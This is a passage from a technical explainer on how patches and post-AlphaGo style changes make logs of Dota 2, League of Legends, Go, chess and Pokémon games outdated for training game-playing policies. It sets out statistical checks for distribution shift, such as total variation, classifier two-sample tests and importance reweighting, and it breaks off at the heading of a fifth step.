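The length of the patch notes is a poor guide to how outdated older game logs have become. Zhang and Keegan built a severity index by counting each patch's changes by type and weighting them using the survey. More severe patches tended to produce larger shifts in picks, but with only 11 patches, none of the relationships was statistically significant. Patch 6.87 shifted picks far more than its severity score predicted.

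League of Legends is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Tran and colleagues, 2021) compared matches before and after each of 62 patches, using 437,000 matches from mid-2014 to the end of 2016. Patch 4.20 raised the average player's kills by 0.5 per match and patch 6.9 by over 0.4, while the other patches had far smaller effects. The number of patches since a log ended is therefore a poor guide to how outdated it is, because one large patch can change play more than 20 small ones.

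Patches also affect champions they don't change. He and colleagues found that the win rates of two popular champions, Lucian and Vayne, moved in opposite directions from patch to patch, with a correlation of −0.46. The two usually compete for the same role, so a buff to one hurts the other. Deleting only the logged games of patched champions therefore wouldn't be enough. The people who play just after a patch may also differ from those who played before, and the researchers couldn't rule this out as a cause of some effects.

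### Patches target the most common characters

Patches tend to nerf (weaken) the characters with the most data. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) studies the ten League of Legends world championships from 2016 to 2025. The publisher, Riot Games, releases a patch shortly before each one. Kwak had a language model read the patch notes, classify 1,090 changes to champions (playable characters) as buffs (improvements), nerfs or neither, and rate their strength from 1 to 3. Kwak then checked a sample of 120 by hand. Kwak measured popularity mainly by *presence*, the share of games in which either team picks a champion or bans it (forbids its use for that game).

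Among the 10% of champions with the highest presence, the patches nerfed 52% and buffed 1%. Among the bottom 80%, they nerfed 6% and buffed 23%. This follows from Riot's published policy, under which a champion qualifies for a nerf when its presence at major tournaments reaches 90% in one patch or 80% in two consecutive patches. At the championships, the presence of buffed champions rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points from the preceding regional games, while that of nerfed champions fell by 12.6.

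Kwak also calculated how exposed each team was to the changes. With small changes of notation, the same formula works for a log:

$$E=\sum_c w(c)\,\delta(c)$$

Here $w(c)$ is the share of logged picks that went to champion $c$, and $\delta(c)$ is the sum of its changes since then, with buffs positive and nerfs negative. If 20% of the picks went to a champion with a nerf of strength 2 and 10% to one with a buff of strength 1, then $E = -0.4 + 0.1 = -0.3$. Because buffs and nerfs can cancel out in this sum, it helps to report them separately. On average, 33% of a team's picks in the 100 days before a championship were champions that the new patches weakened overall, and 8% were champions they strengthened. Around two-fifths of the picks in a log only a few months old could thus be champions whose strength has since changed. The measure leaves out changes to items and the game's general systems,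 because independent coders often disagreed about whom these would help.

Kwak couldn't tell whether the affected teams lost more. A team whose exposure was one standard deviation more favourable than its opponent's won 1.3 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +3.7. With 1,097 championship games, the study could usually detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more. Even a firm finding of no effect wouldn't carry over to a trained policy with fixed weights, which can't read the patch notes, practise or choose other champions as human teams can.

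*A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) describes a way to forecast how a patch will change the metagame, and reports high accuracy on past balance changes in Pokémon Showdown. Such a forecast could help someone reweight a log of old games before any games are played on the new patch, but it would correct only the mix of teams.

### Describing characters by what they do

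New characters cause a more basic problem, because many models represent a character by its name. Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues (2023) explain the usual method, one-hot encoding, in *Beyond the Meta*. In a game with four characters, the first is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A fifth character needs a fifth position, and a network built for four inputs can't accept it.

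Reserving an empty input position in advance lets the network run when a new character is added, but the network learns nothing about that character. The input is zero in every training game, so training never adjusts its weights. When the character appears, the input becomes 1, and the network multiplies it by the random weights it started with. A redesigned character causes an error that is harder to notice, because the character keeps its old vector even if it now heals allies instead of attacking enemies.

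Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues described Dota 2 heroes by their abilities instead of their names. They collected each hero's basic attributes and the properties of its abilities, such as damage or effect on movement speed. An algorithm then grouped similar abilities into 68 clusters, and each hero became a list of how many abilities it has in each cluster. With only three clusters, a hero with two abilities in the first and one in the third would be (2, 0, 1). A team is the sum of its five heroes' lists. A new hero can be described with the same 68 counts, because each of its abilities is assigned to the nearest existing cluster.

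To test this, they trained three neural networks to predict how many kills each team would have at the end of a professional match. All three received the length of the match. One received nothing else, one also received hero names, and one received the ability clusters. The data came from 61,254 matches. Training used versions 7.27 to 7.31, and the researchers held back all matches from 7.32, which added the hero Muerta, and 7.33, which added a new type of hero. They report AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (They don't explain how they turned kill counts into two classes.)

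| Input besides match length | New matches, 7.27–7.31 | 7.32 | 7.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hero names | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ability clusters | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The network with ability clusters kept its accuracy across both updates. But the table doesn't show that hero names go out of date, because the predictions of the network with names were already no better than guesses on the versions it had trained on. It predicted the same number of kills for both teams in nearly all matches, so it had learned almost nothing from the names. Names do carry information, since earlier work that Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues review predicted winners from hero selection alone with scores of about 64% to 71%. A fair test of whether names go out of date would need a name-based network that works on the old versions.

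The test of new characters is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report one figure for all 16,564 matches in version 7.32 and no separate figure for the matches with Muerta. The overall figure might barely change even if the network failed whenever she appeared. They also collected ability data from all seven versions and don't say that they left out the last two when forming the clusters, so the clusters may be based partly on data about Muerta.

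A drawback of ability clusters is that a hero's vector doesn't change if a patch shortens a cooldown but the ability stays in the same cluster. That may not matter for predicting kills, but a policy has to account for when the ability can be used again.

### Newer tests across patches

*Dota 2 hero buff and nerf predictions based on professional match data* (Azanata, Gustalika and Permadi, 2026) offers apparent evidence of decay. The study trained a model to classify heroes as overpowered, underpowered or balanced, and it reached 94% accuracy in cross-validation. The study then checked the model's classifications from one version against the next patch, expecting nerfs for overpowered heroes and buffs for underpowered ones. Across six successive transitions from version 7.39 to 7.40b, accuracy ranged from 44% to 67% and averaged 56%. Always predicting "no change" would have scored 61%.

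The drop from 94% to 56% mostly reflects a difference between the two tasks. The researchers defined "overpowered" and "underpowered" by a hero's win rate and pick rate, and they also gave the model both rates as inputs, so cross-validation tested whether it could recover that definition. The test across patches required predicting the decisions of the developer, Valve, which also considers amateur games and its own design goals. Neither figure measures how well knowledge of play in one version carries over to the next.

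In *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, Guan and Tung (2026) fitted a model to predict results on the oldest 80% of 5,135 professional games and tested it on the newest 20%. This kind of time split works for logs in general. The games span about 80 patches between 2024 and 2026. The average squared error of the model's predicted probabilities was 0.2230, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Refitting the model before every game gave 0.2207, but on a different and longer run of games, so the difference isn't a clean measure of how much the model's accuracy decays over time.

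Older results kept some value in this test. A model that used only teams' recent form did worse (0.2351) than models with one fixed strength per team (0.2268 and 0.2301), and combining recent form with fixed strength did best. None of these models use champion data, so a patch can make their predictions worse only by changing which teams are good, and strong teams probably adapt to most patches.

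### From predicting games to playing them

Predicting the result of a match is much easier than playing it. A forecaster makes one prediction per match, about human players who have already had a chance to adapt to the patch, and a wrong prediction doesn't affect the match. A StarCraft II game in the data of Mathieu and colleagues lasts about 15,000 steps, and the player acts on roughly one in 12, making about 1,250 decisions. A policy with a habit that a patch has made harmful may repeat it many times in one game, and the errors compound. So a forecaster that got worse after a patch would only suggest that a policy would too, and one that stayed accurate would be weak evidence that a policy would still play well.

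The closest evidence about a policy comes from OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent from 2019. It learned by *self-play*, mostly against its current self and sometimes against past versions, rather than from human games. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), Valve released a new version of Dota 2 every few months, and the trained model then performed worse. OpenAI's engineers adapted it with "surgery", a method that alters the network to fit a changed game or model without restarting the training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stresses that surgery must leave the agent's behaviour exactly the same, because past versions served as practice opponents and a mistake would have weakened them permanently.

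Surgery lets the old policy run in the new game, but the policy still has to learn the new rules through more self-play. OpenAI Five could start this training as soon as a patch came out. A policy trained only on human games can't be updated until people have played the new version and stopped experimenting with it.

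## Go: the same rules, but different human play after 2016

A balance patch changes a game's rules and its players' habits at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the errors in an old log. Go comes close to separating the two effects. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. The rules stayed the same afterwards, but professionals began to play differently.

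One rule has changed over the decades. White receives extra points, called *komi*, as compensation for moving second, and the usual amount has risen. *PGD* (Gao, 2022), a dataset of 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021, contains 21,980 games with a komi of 5.5, 46,952 with 6.5 and 26,819 with 7.5. Black won 55.5% of the few games with a komi of 4.5 but 46.9% of those with 7.5. Comparing games from the 1970s with today's therefore mixes the effect of the rule change with changes in players' habits. But the main professional organizations had settled on 6.5 or 7.5 well before 2016, so komi can't explain the changes in play after AlphaGo.

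### Better moves and newer ones

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021.

To measure the quality of a decision, the researchers used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program preferred. If the estimates are 49% and 52%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. Analyzing the whole dataset this way took 58 billion simulated game patterns. To measure novelty, they identified when a game's sequence of moves first differed from those of all earlier games.

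Human Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions, so players weren't just experimenting at random.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measures the improvement using 750,990 moves from 25,033 games between 2015 and 2019. It compares play before and after February 2017, when players first got access to an open program of this kind, Leela. Before then, the average professional move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points below what the program's move would have given. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The worst mistake in a game also became 4 to 7 points smaller.

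The improvement was largest early in the game. Gao finds a similar pattern using KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human. The share of professional moves that match KataGo's preferred move rose sharply after 2016, mostly within the first 50 moves. Later positions vary too much for players to copy a program's moves. So an archive from before 2016 is probably most outdated in the opening.

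### Did the programs cause the change?

Shin and colleagues compare professionals before and after the arrival of superhuman programs. The programs arrived for all of these players, so there is no comparison group without AI, and other changes in training or in who turned professional could have contributed to the improvement in play. The measure of quality also favours players who copy programs, because a program evaluates the moves. This bias is less of a concern because the programs really are stronger, but it could exaggerate the size of the improvement. The researchers present AI as a possible cause of the improvement.

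Other evidence strengthens the case that AI caused the change in play. In a 2023 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues report that younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more. A general rise in standards wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, although young players may learn faster from any source. Professionals also credited AlphaGo directly. In comments published by DeepMind (2017), the world champion Zhou Ruiyang says everyone is trying "a style that hasn't been tried before". DeepMind had an interest in choosing such comments, but players did adopt specific moves that AlphaGo had made and that were rejected in earlier theory.

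For someone training a policy on old games, when human play changed matters more than why, because the policy will be equally out of date whatever the cause. The cause is more useful for guessing when play will change again.

### A short burst of change, and a lasting difference

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, attributes less influence to AI, calling the disruption modest and short-lived. He tracked how often players chose each combination of first two moves in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He compared each period with the one before it using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. The divergence spiked in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, cites this result as a warning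 against inferring durable change from short-term novelty.

But the divergence between successive years measures how fast play is changing, not how far it has moved. Suppose the share of one opening jumps from 10% to 60% in 2018 and then stays there. The divergence spikes once and returns to zero, but a log that ends in 2015 still underrepresents that opening by just as much. The first two moves are also a coarse measure. Beheim found a similar spike and decline in moves three to five, but no new families of openings, which suggests that much of what can be learned about the opening from old games still applies.

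His longer record also shows that players can change their habits without help from computers. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticized a particular eighth move. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. An offline reinforcement learner trained on those games would still rate the move favorably, and an imitator would still predict it.

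Another opening disappeared in Japan between the 17th and 19th centuries and returned in the late 20th century with new continuations. Reweighting the old games to match the opening's current popularity would not update their continuations.

### One opening in a pooled archive

Players often begin by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each of the two nearest edges. The opponent can then invade the corner at the 3-3 point. The invader gets the corner, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Players traditionally thought that invading early gave the defender too much.

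In 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017, AlphaGo played an early 3-3 invasion twice. In a later series of 50 games against itself, it did so about 40 times, according to a commentary by the professional Michael Redmond published by the American Go Association. Human professionals soon began playing it too. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* reports that Ke Jie, then widely considered the world's best player, used the invasion in almost every official game leading up to his May 2017 match with AlphaGo. Another writer for the American Go Association notes that professionals were playing it as early as Black's third move, which any strong player would have laughed at a year before.

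The defender's replies changed too. According to the Go strategy blog resigning in sente (2021), one formerly standard reply, a simple extension of the wall, has largely disappeared from high-level openings because it gives the defender too little.

These sources don't give yearly frequencies for human players, so the percentages in the following example are invented. Suppose professionals invaded early in 2% of suitable positions before 2016 and do so in 40% today. Suppose also that defenders used the old extension after 90% of the early invasions then and 5% now. In Beheim's archive, about 73% of the games are from before 2016 and 27% are from 2016 or later. If suitable positions were equally common in both periods, a network trained on such an archive without dates would learn the following:

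| | Before 2016 | Today | Pooled archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early invasion | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| Chance of the old extension in reply | 90% | 5% | 15% |

The network predicts the invasion less than a third as often as it should, and the outdated reply three times as often as it should. The pooled figures match neither period. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes the same effect in chess, where a network trained without clock information learns "a single averaged policy" for relaxed and hurried play.

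The general formula is

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_t p(t\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,t)$$

where $a$ is a move, $s$ is a position and $t$ is the period of the game. The weight $p(t\mid s)$ is the share of the logged examples *of that position* that come from period $t$. Old games make up 73% of the archive but supply only 12% of its early invasions, because few people invaded early then. The prediction of the reply is therefore closer to current play than one might expect. Pooling does the most damage in positions that were common in both periods but where players now choose differently, such as the position just before the invasion.

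A network that receives the earlier moves of a game can infer the period from them, much as it can infer an opponent's style, but the first few moves provide little evidence.

### Telling the network the date and the players' rank

A more direct solution is to label every game with its date and the players' ranks, and give the network these labels along with the position. It then learns $p(a\mid s,t,r)$, where $r$ is the rank. In the example, it could learn 2% under an old date and 40% under a recent one. After training, the user chooses the date and rank. Mathieu and colleagues did the same with player ratings in StarCraft II.

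Keeping the old games and labeling them lets the network use all of them to learn what hasn't changed, such as how to capture stones. It needs the labels only to learn the differences.

KataGo's developers released a network of this kind in July 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as trained on a large number of human games, to predict the moves of players of all ranks and periods. Ranks in Go run from about 20 kyu for near-beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. The documentation for KataGo's analysis engine lists these main settings:

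| Setting | Whose moves the network imitates |
|---|---|
| `preaz_20k` to `preaz_9d` | Players of the chosen rank, with the opening style of 2016, before AlphaZero |
| `rank_20k` to `rank_9d` | Players of the chosen rank, with a modern opening style |
| `proyear_1800` to `proyear_2023` | Professionals and strong trainees, from the chosen year "and surrounding years" |

The documentation confirms that the network separates play before and after AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games) and lets the user select a year for professional players. For everyone else, the choice of date is coarse. A user can ask for a 5-kyu player of 2016 or a modern one, but not for a 5-kyu player of 1990.

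The announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* reports "a very sharp transition" in the 3-3 invasion as the year setting passes 2017 and 2018. The timing matches the opening's history, which is good evidence that the network uses the date. But the report is based on a video of a few early positions, made with a less-trained version of the network, and doesn't show how accurately each setting predicts games from its own year. Including "surrounding years" may also blur a change this fast, because a setting for 2017 could mix games from before and after it.

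To match human play as closely as possible, the documentation recommends choosing moves at random according to the network's probabilities, without search. With search, the program finds tactics that players of the chosen rank would miss. At high dan levels, however, the network may be too weak without search, because its predictions resemble a top player's first instinct. So if it fails to predict a 2023 professional's moves, the reason may be the lack of search rather than an outdated style.

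The labels are also imperfect, because the training data include inaccurate ranks, players who deliberately hide their strength, and people who cheated with AI. Cheating could particularly affect the date setting, since some moves labeled as modern human play may be a program's. Users can give the two players different ranks, but the documentation warns that the network may behave badly when they are more than nine ranks apart, because its training data include few such games.

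Imitating modern humans on both sides isn't ideal for an agent meant to win. The documentation suggests using the human network only to predict the opponent's moves, while KataGo's normal network guides the agent's own. In the suggested settings, about 80% of the search at the opponent's turns follows the human predictions. In principle, a developer could use this method to choose the period of the simulated opponents without making the agent play in that period's style. The documentation calls the method experimental and warns that it might backfire.

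### Styles that arise after the last game

A date label lets a network imitate different periods in its training data, but not a style that nobody had played yet. If the network had been trained at the end of 2015, early 3-3 invasions would have been so rare in its data that no available year's label would have produced them 40% of the time. If each year had a separate input, the one for 2018 would be untrained, like the input for a new Dota 2 hero. If the year were a single number, the network would extrapolate from earlier trends, which did not point to the invasion. AlphaGo's own games were a better guide, but nobody could know in advance which of its moves people would adopt.

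The labels can help to find out which period a set of games resembles. On the same forum page as the announcement, KataGo's developer suggests estimating a player's rank by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each rank setting gives to the player's actual moves. The same calculation works for years:

$$L(t)=\sum_i \log p(a_i\mid s_i,t)$$

Small differences in the probability of each move compound over a game. If the 2023 setting gives the actual moves a typical probability of 42% and the 2015 setting gives them 40%, then after 100 moves the evidence favours 2023 by about 130 to 1. The developer cautions that a few very surprising moves can distort the total. The method can only assign games to the available years, so it would date games from 2026 to 2023 or earlier, however much play had changed since.

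### Accuracy on later games

Recent chess studies have tested networks that predict human moves on games played after their training data, but they don't seem to measure how quickly the predictions get worse over time. *Otter* (2026) trained a move predictor on games from 2024 and tested it on games from February 2025, so that no test games could leak into training. A single later month can't show a decline. Giving the network the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over the position alone, and adding the time format and clock pressure raised it by another 2.38. The chess paper on averaged policies also tests on later games, but "temporal" in its title refers to time on the clock, not calendar dates.

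*Chessformer* (2026) tests its human-imitation model, Maia-3, on games from 2022, which are older than the games it learned from, played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The test also leaves out the first 10 moves of each game because models can easily memorize them, but those are among the moves where a change in fashion would be easiest to detect.

Even a test on later games could miss the problem if it reported only average accuracy. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, tracked move frequencies from 1971 to 2019 and found that they varied little in some positions and a lot in others. If new habits affect 5% of positions, and a model's accuracy there falls from 50% to 20%, its overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. But if those positions come up in the opening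 of most games, a policy that relies on the model will misjudge its opponents in most games too.

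## How to check a log against current games, step by step

Grigsby and colleagues judged that old Pokémon games might be close enough to current ones, but they didn't measure the difference. A developer could measure it in six steps. The first five need only recorded games, and in the sixth the policy plays real opponents.

The running example is a log of first-generation OU replays that ends in December 2025, which the developer compares with a fresh sample of ladder games from November 2026. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The audit has to keep three questions apart:

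- Do the old and new games differ?
- Does the log cover current play?
- Does any difference matter to this particular policy?

Steps 2 and 3 test for differences between old and new games, step 4 for gaps in coverage, and steps 5 and 6 for effects on the policy. A log can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Old and new games may differ in ways that never affect a game's result, and even when the two samples are very similar, the new one may contain a strategy that beats the policy every time.

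### Step 1: Define the current population and sample it

"People who play first-generation OU" is too vague a target, because the ladder matches players of similar rating. A policy rated 1700 will mostly meet opponents near 1700, so its developer should sample games from that range. For a policy on the ladder, the sample should count games rather than players, because someone who plays 300 games a month is a far more likely opponent than someone who plays three. It's best to write down the target's definition before looking at any data, since the later steps leave room for many choices.

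The November sample should include battles whether or not a player saved them, and Metamon's download program makes this possible. Running two copies of such a program separately would show roughly how many battles each one misses. If the target is human players, the developer should also exclude known agents by username. Later steps should compare only what the replays revealed, because guesses about the hidden parts of a team can blur a real trend or create a false one.

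In several steps, the developer trains a model on some games and tests it on others. Players reuse their teams, so a model could do well by memorizing a particular player's favourite team. To prevent this, the developer randomly assigns each username to either training or testing and uses the same assignment for old and new games. Because every game has two players, an even split pairs a training player with a test player in about half of the games, which the developer has to drop. Splitting the players 80/20 keeps 68% of the games, but leaves only 4% of the total for testing. Experts with several usernames can still end up in both groups.

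If the sample passes these checks, later results at least concern the right opponents. Otherwise, a difference in step 2 or 3 could come from the collection method alone, for example because the program missed most battles at certain hours.

### Step 2: Compare frequencies

The simplest check is to compare how often players choose each option in the log and in current games. The lead, the Pokémon a player sends out first, is a good place to start because every replay shows it, however short the battle.

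| Lead | Log | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alakazam | 30% | 20% |
| Jynx | 25% | 20% |
| Starmie | 20% | 30% |
| Gengar | 10% | 15% |
| Any other | 15% | 15% |

*Total variation distance* summarizes such a table in one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

The distance here is half of 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 0 percentage points, or 0.15, so 15% of the logged players would have to change their lead for the two columns to match. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

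The distance also limits how much a change in the frequencies of leads can affect the policy's overall win rate. If people with a given lead play as they did before, that win rate can change by at most the distance times the gap between the policy's best and worst win rates against the different leads. With a distance of 0.15 and a gap of 20 points, the limit is 3 points. In the example with styles A and B from the first section, the distance was 0.3 and the gap was 25 points, so the limit was 7.5 points, and the win rate fell by exactly that much.

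Two samples from the same population also differ by chance, so the distance needs a control. The developer divides the November players into two random halves and measures the distance between them. With 1,000 leads in each half, that distance would typically be 0.03 or 0.04. The distance between one half and 1,000 leads from the log is 0.15, well above that.

The control matters more when there are many categories. If the developer compares complete teams of six, most will occur only once or twice. The distance between the log and November might then be 0.94 and the control 0.92, in which case the 0.94 is little evidence that the log differs from current play. Both comparisons have to use the same sample sizes, because smaller samples give larger distances. A second control, comparing October with November, shows how much play changes in an ordinary month.

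The same calculation works for moves, but it should compare players in similar situations. If people used to switch out of bad matchups and now switch mainly to surprise their opponents, the total number of switches may stay the same even though play has changed.

A log can also pass this step and still badly mislead a policy. Suppose half of all teams have Pokémon X and half have Pokémon Y, both in the log and today. In the log, the same teams have both, but today every team has exactly one. Each Pokémon's frequency is unchanged, so the distance for single Pokémon is zero. But a policy trained on the log will predict Y when a team has X, and today it will always be wrong. Comparing pairs would reveal the change, with a distance of 1.

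A pass means only that the frequencies on the developer's list are about the same in the log and in current games. A fail is easier to act on, because the table shows which choices have changed and by how much.

### Step 3: Train a classifier to tell old games from new

Nobody can list every combination of Pokémon and moves that might have changed, but a classifier can search for them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the method, which they trace to work by Jerome Friedman in 2003. For game logs, it works like this:

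1. Take equal numbers of old and new games and label them "old" and "new".
2. Divide them into a training set and a test set (here by player, as in step 1).
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% that guessing would give.

If old and new games don't differ, the accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$, where $n$ is the number of test games. For 1,000 games, this is 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is nearly four standard errors above 50%, and an accuracy that high would occur less than once in 10,000 tests if there were no difference.

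Smaller differences take more games to detect. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% has about a 35% chance of passing the usual 5% significance threshold with 1,000 test games and a 99% chance with 10,000.

With equal numbers of old and new games, the best possible classifier is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}TV$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between the old and new games. An accuracy of 56% therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.12. The best classifier using only the leads would reach 57.5%, so this one misses some of the differences in the table above. Low accuracy can mean that the games are similar or that the classifier is poor.

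If the classifier reaches 99%, something other than play is probably revealing the date. Showdown may have changed the format of its battle records, or the old replays may include an upload time. Differences in how the games were collected can also reveal the date. The developer should give the classifier only the information the policy receives, and read the games it classified with the most confidence. If all the games it classified as new contain the same odd line of text, the developer should remove that line and run the test again.

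**Dependent games.** The standard error of 1.6 points assumes 1,000 independent games. If 100 people played ten games each, mostly with the same teams, the games contain less information. With a correlation of 0.2 between the classifier's successes on two games by the same person, the 1,000 games contain about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.6 points. An accuracy of 56% is then only 2.3 standard errors above chance. Treating every turn as a separate example would overstate the information even more. The developer can use one test game per player or run a permutation test, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) mentions as an alternative to the formula. In a permutation test, the developer shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled accuracy reaches 56%. Each shuffle has to move all of a player's games from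 one period together.

#### Differences that do no harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested many ways of detecting such shifts in image data and found that some shifts didn't reduce a classifier's accuracy. They trained an image classifier on COIL-100, a set of photos of objects from all angles, using angles from 0° to 175°, and tested it on 180° to 355°. Their tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This difference, caused by sixes that lean slightly to the right in the training set, didn't reduce accuracy either.

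A game log can fail in the same harmless way. Players may have replaced one move with another that does nearly the same thing, and the classifier may get its 56% from detecting that change. If the policy's best reply to both moves is the same, the change won't affect its win rate.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift harms the original model by testing it on the examples that the classifier labels as new with the most confidence. For a policy that imitates people, the developer could take the 200 November games rated most "new" and see whether the policy predicts the players' moves worse there than in typical old games. This usually needs no extra labeling, since the replay usually shows what the player chose. The test can give an early warning of worse predictions, but it doesn't measure whether the policy wins less often.

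#### Other tests

A *kernel test* needs no classifier. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, choose a function $k$ that measures how similar two examples are, and calculate

$$MMD^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two old games and $y$ and $y'$ are two new ones. If old games resemble each other more than they resemble new ones, the result is above zero. The basic version compares every pair, which for 20,000 games means about 200 million comparisons. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster, less sensitive version, and *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) offers a more recent one. But somebody has to define the similarity of two Pokémon battles, and the resulting number is harder to interpret than "56% correct".

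In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method overall was to run old and new images through an existing image classifier and compare its predictions. With 100 new images, this detected 47% of the simulated shifts, while a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21%. With 1,000 new images, the figures were 70% and 51%. The equivalent for a game log would be to give the trained policy old and new positions and compare the probabilities it assigns to each action. This would tend to ignore changes that don't affect the policy's choices, but it would also miss a new strategy that the policy fails to respond to when it should.

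### Step 4: Calculate weights and look for gaps

The classifier from step 3 can also show how to reweight the log. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability it gives that game $x$ is new. The weight is then

$$w(x)=\frac{n_{\text{log}}}{n_{\text{now}}}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

where $n_{\text{log}}$ and $n_{\text{now}}$ are the numbers of old and new games in the classifier's training set. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives this formula and calculates each example's weight with a classifier that didn't train on it.

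In the earlier example, the log has 70% style A and 30% style B, and the current population has 40% and 60%. With equal numbers of old and new games, a perfect classifier gives a B game a 2/3 chance of being new, because B is twice as common now. Its weight is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. An A game has a 4/11 chance and a weight of 0.571. The first section calculated the same weights from the shares, but with the classifier nobody has to define the styles. If the training set had ten times as many old games as new ones, the probability for a B game would be only 1/6, and the first fraction in the formula would bring the weight back to 2.

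Uneven weights make the results less precise, as the first section noted. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

$$ESS=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In a log of 1,000 games, 700 have a weight of 0.571 and 300 have a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,429, so the effective sample size is 700. The weighted log is about as precise as 700 games drawn from the current population. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

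This loss is modest, but it doesn't establish that the log is representative. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula is a rough approximation with serious limitations. It uses only the weights of the examples in the sample, so it can't detect what the sample lacks.

Suppose today's players also use a style C that never occurs in the log, so that they are 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. The weights are then 0.43 for A and 1.67 for B, and the effective sample size is 665. This is almost the same as before, although a fifth of today's games have no counterpart in the log.

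There are two better ways to look for gaps. One is to check the average weight of the logged games, which should be close to 1 if the log covers current play. In this example it is 0.8, which matches the missing 20%. The effective sample size does not show this gap because it stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. The average can also mislead, because real classifiers are imperfect.

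The more direct way is to start from the November games. For each one, the developer counts the logged games that match it, such as those with the same lead and two of the same teammates, and lists the November games with fewer than ten matches. The developer then repeats the count against a control, a sample of recent games by other players that is as large as the log. If 9% of the November games have too few matches in the log but only 2% have too few in the control, the log covers about 7% of current play poorly. The result depends on how the developer defines a match, because a log can contain every current team and still lack a current way of playing one of them.

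Large weights can also make the effective sample size misleading. Suppose a log has 999 games with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 200. Its effective sample size is 35. If the log happened to miss that one game, the effective sample size would be 999, and the developer would see nothing wrong. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that the measure is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values occur too often to ignore.

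Small classifier errors also matter most when the predicted probability that a game is current is close to 1. With equal numbers of old and new games, a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, and 0.99 gives a weight of 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns about this sensitivity and about unstable weights when old and new data barely overlap. A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) requires for its proof that classifier-based weights work. But capping reduces the weight of the logged games that most resemble current play, so it shifts the results back towards the old mix of games.

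If the effective sample size is low, reweighting this log won't give precise estimates. A high figure means the weights are fairly even. Only the search for unmatched November games gives much evidence about coverage, and only for the features the developer chose.

### Step 5: Train on the past and test on later months

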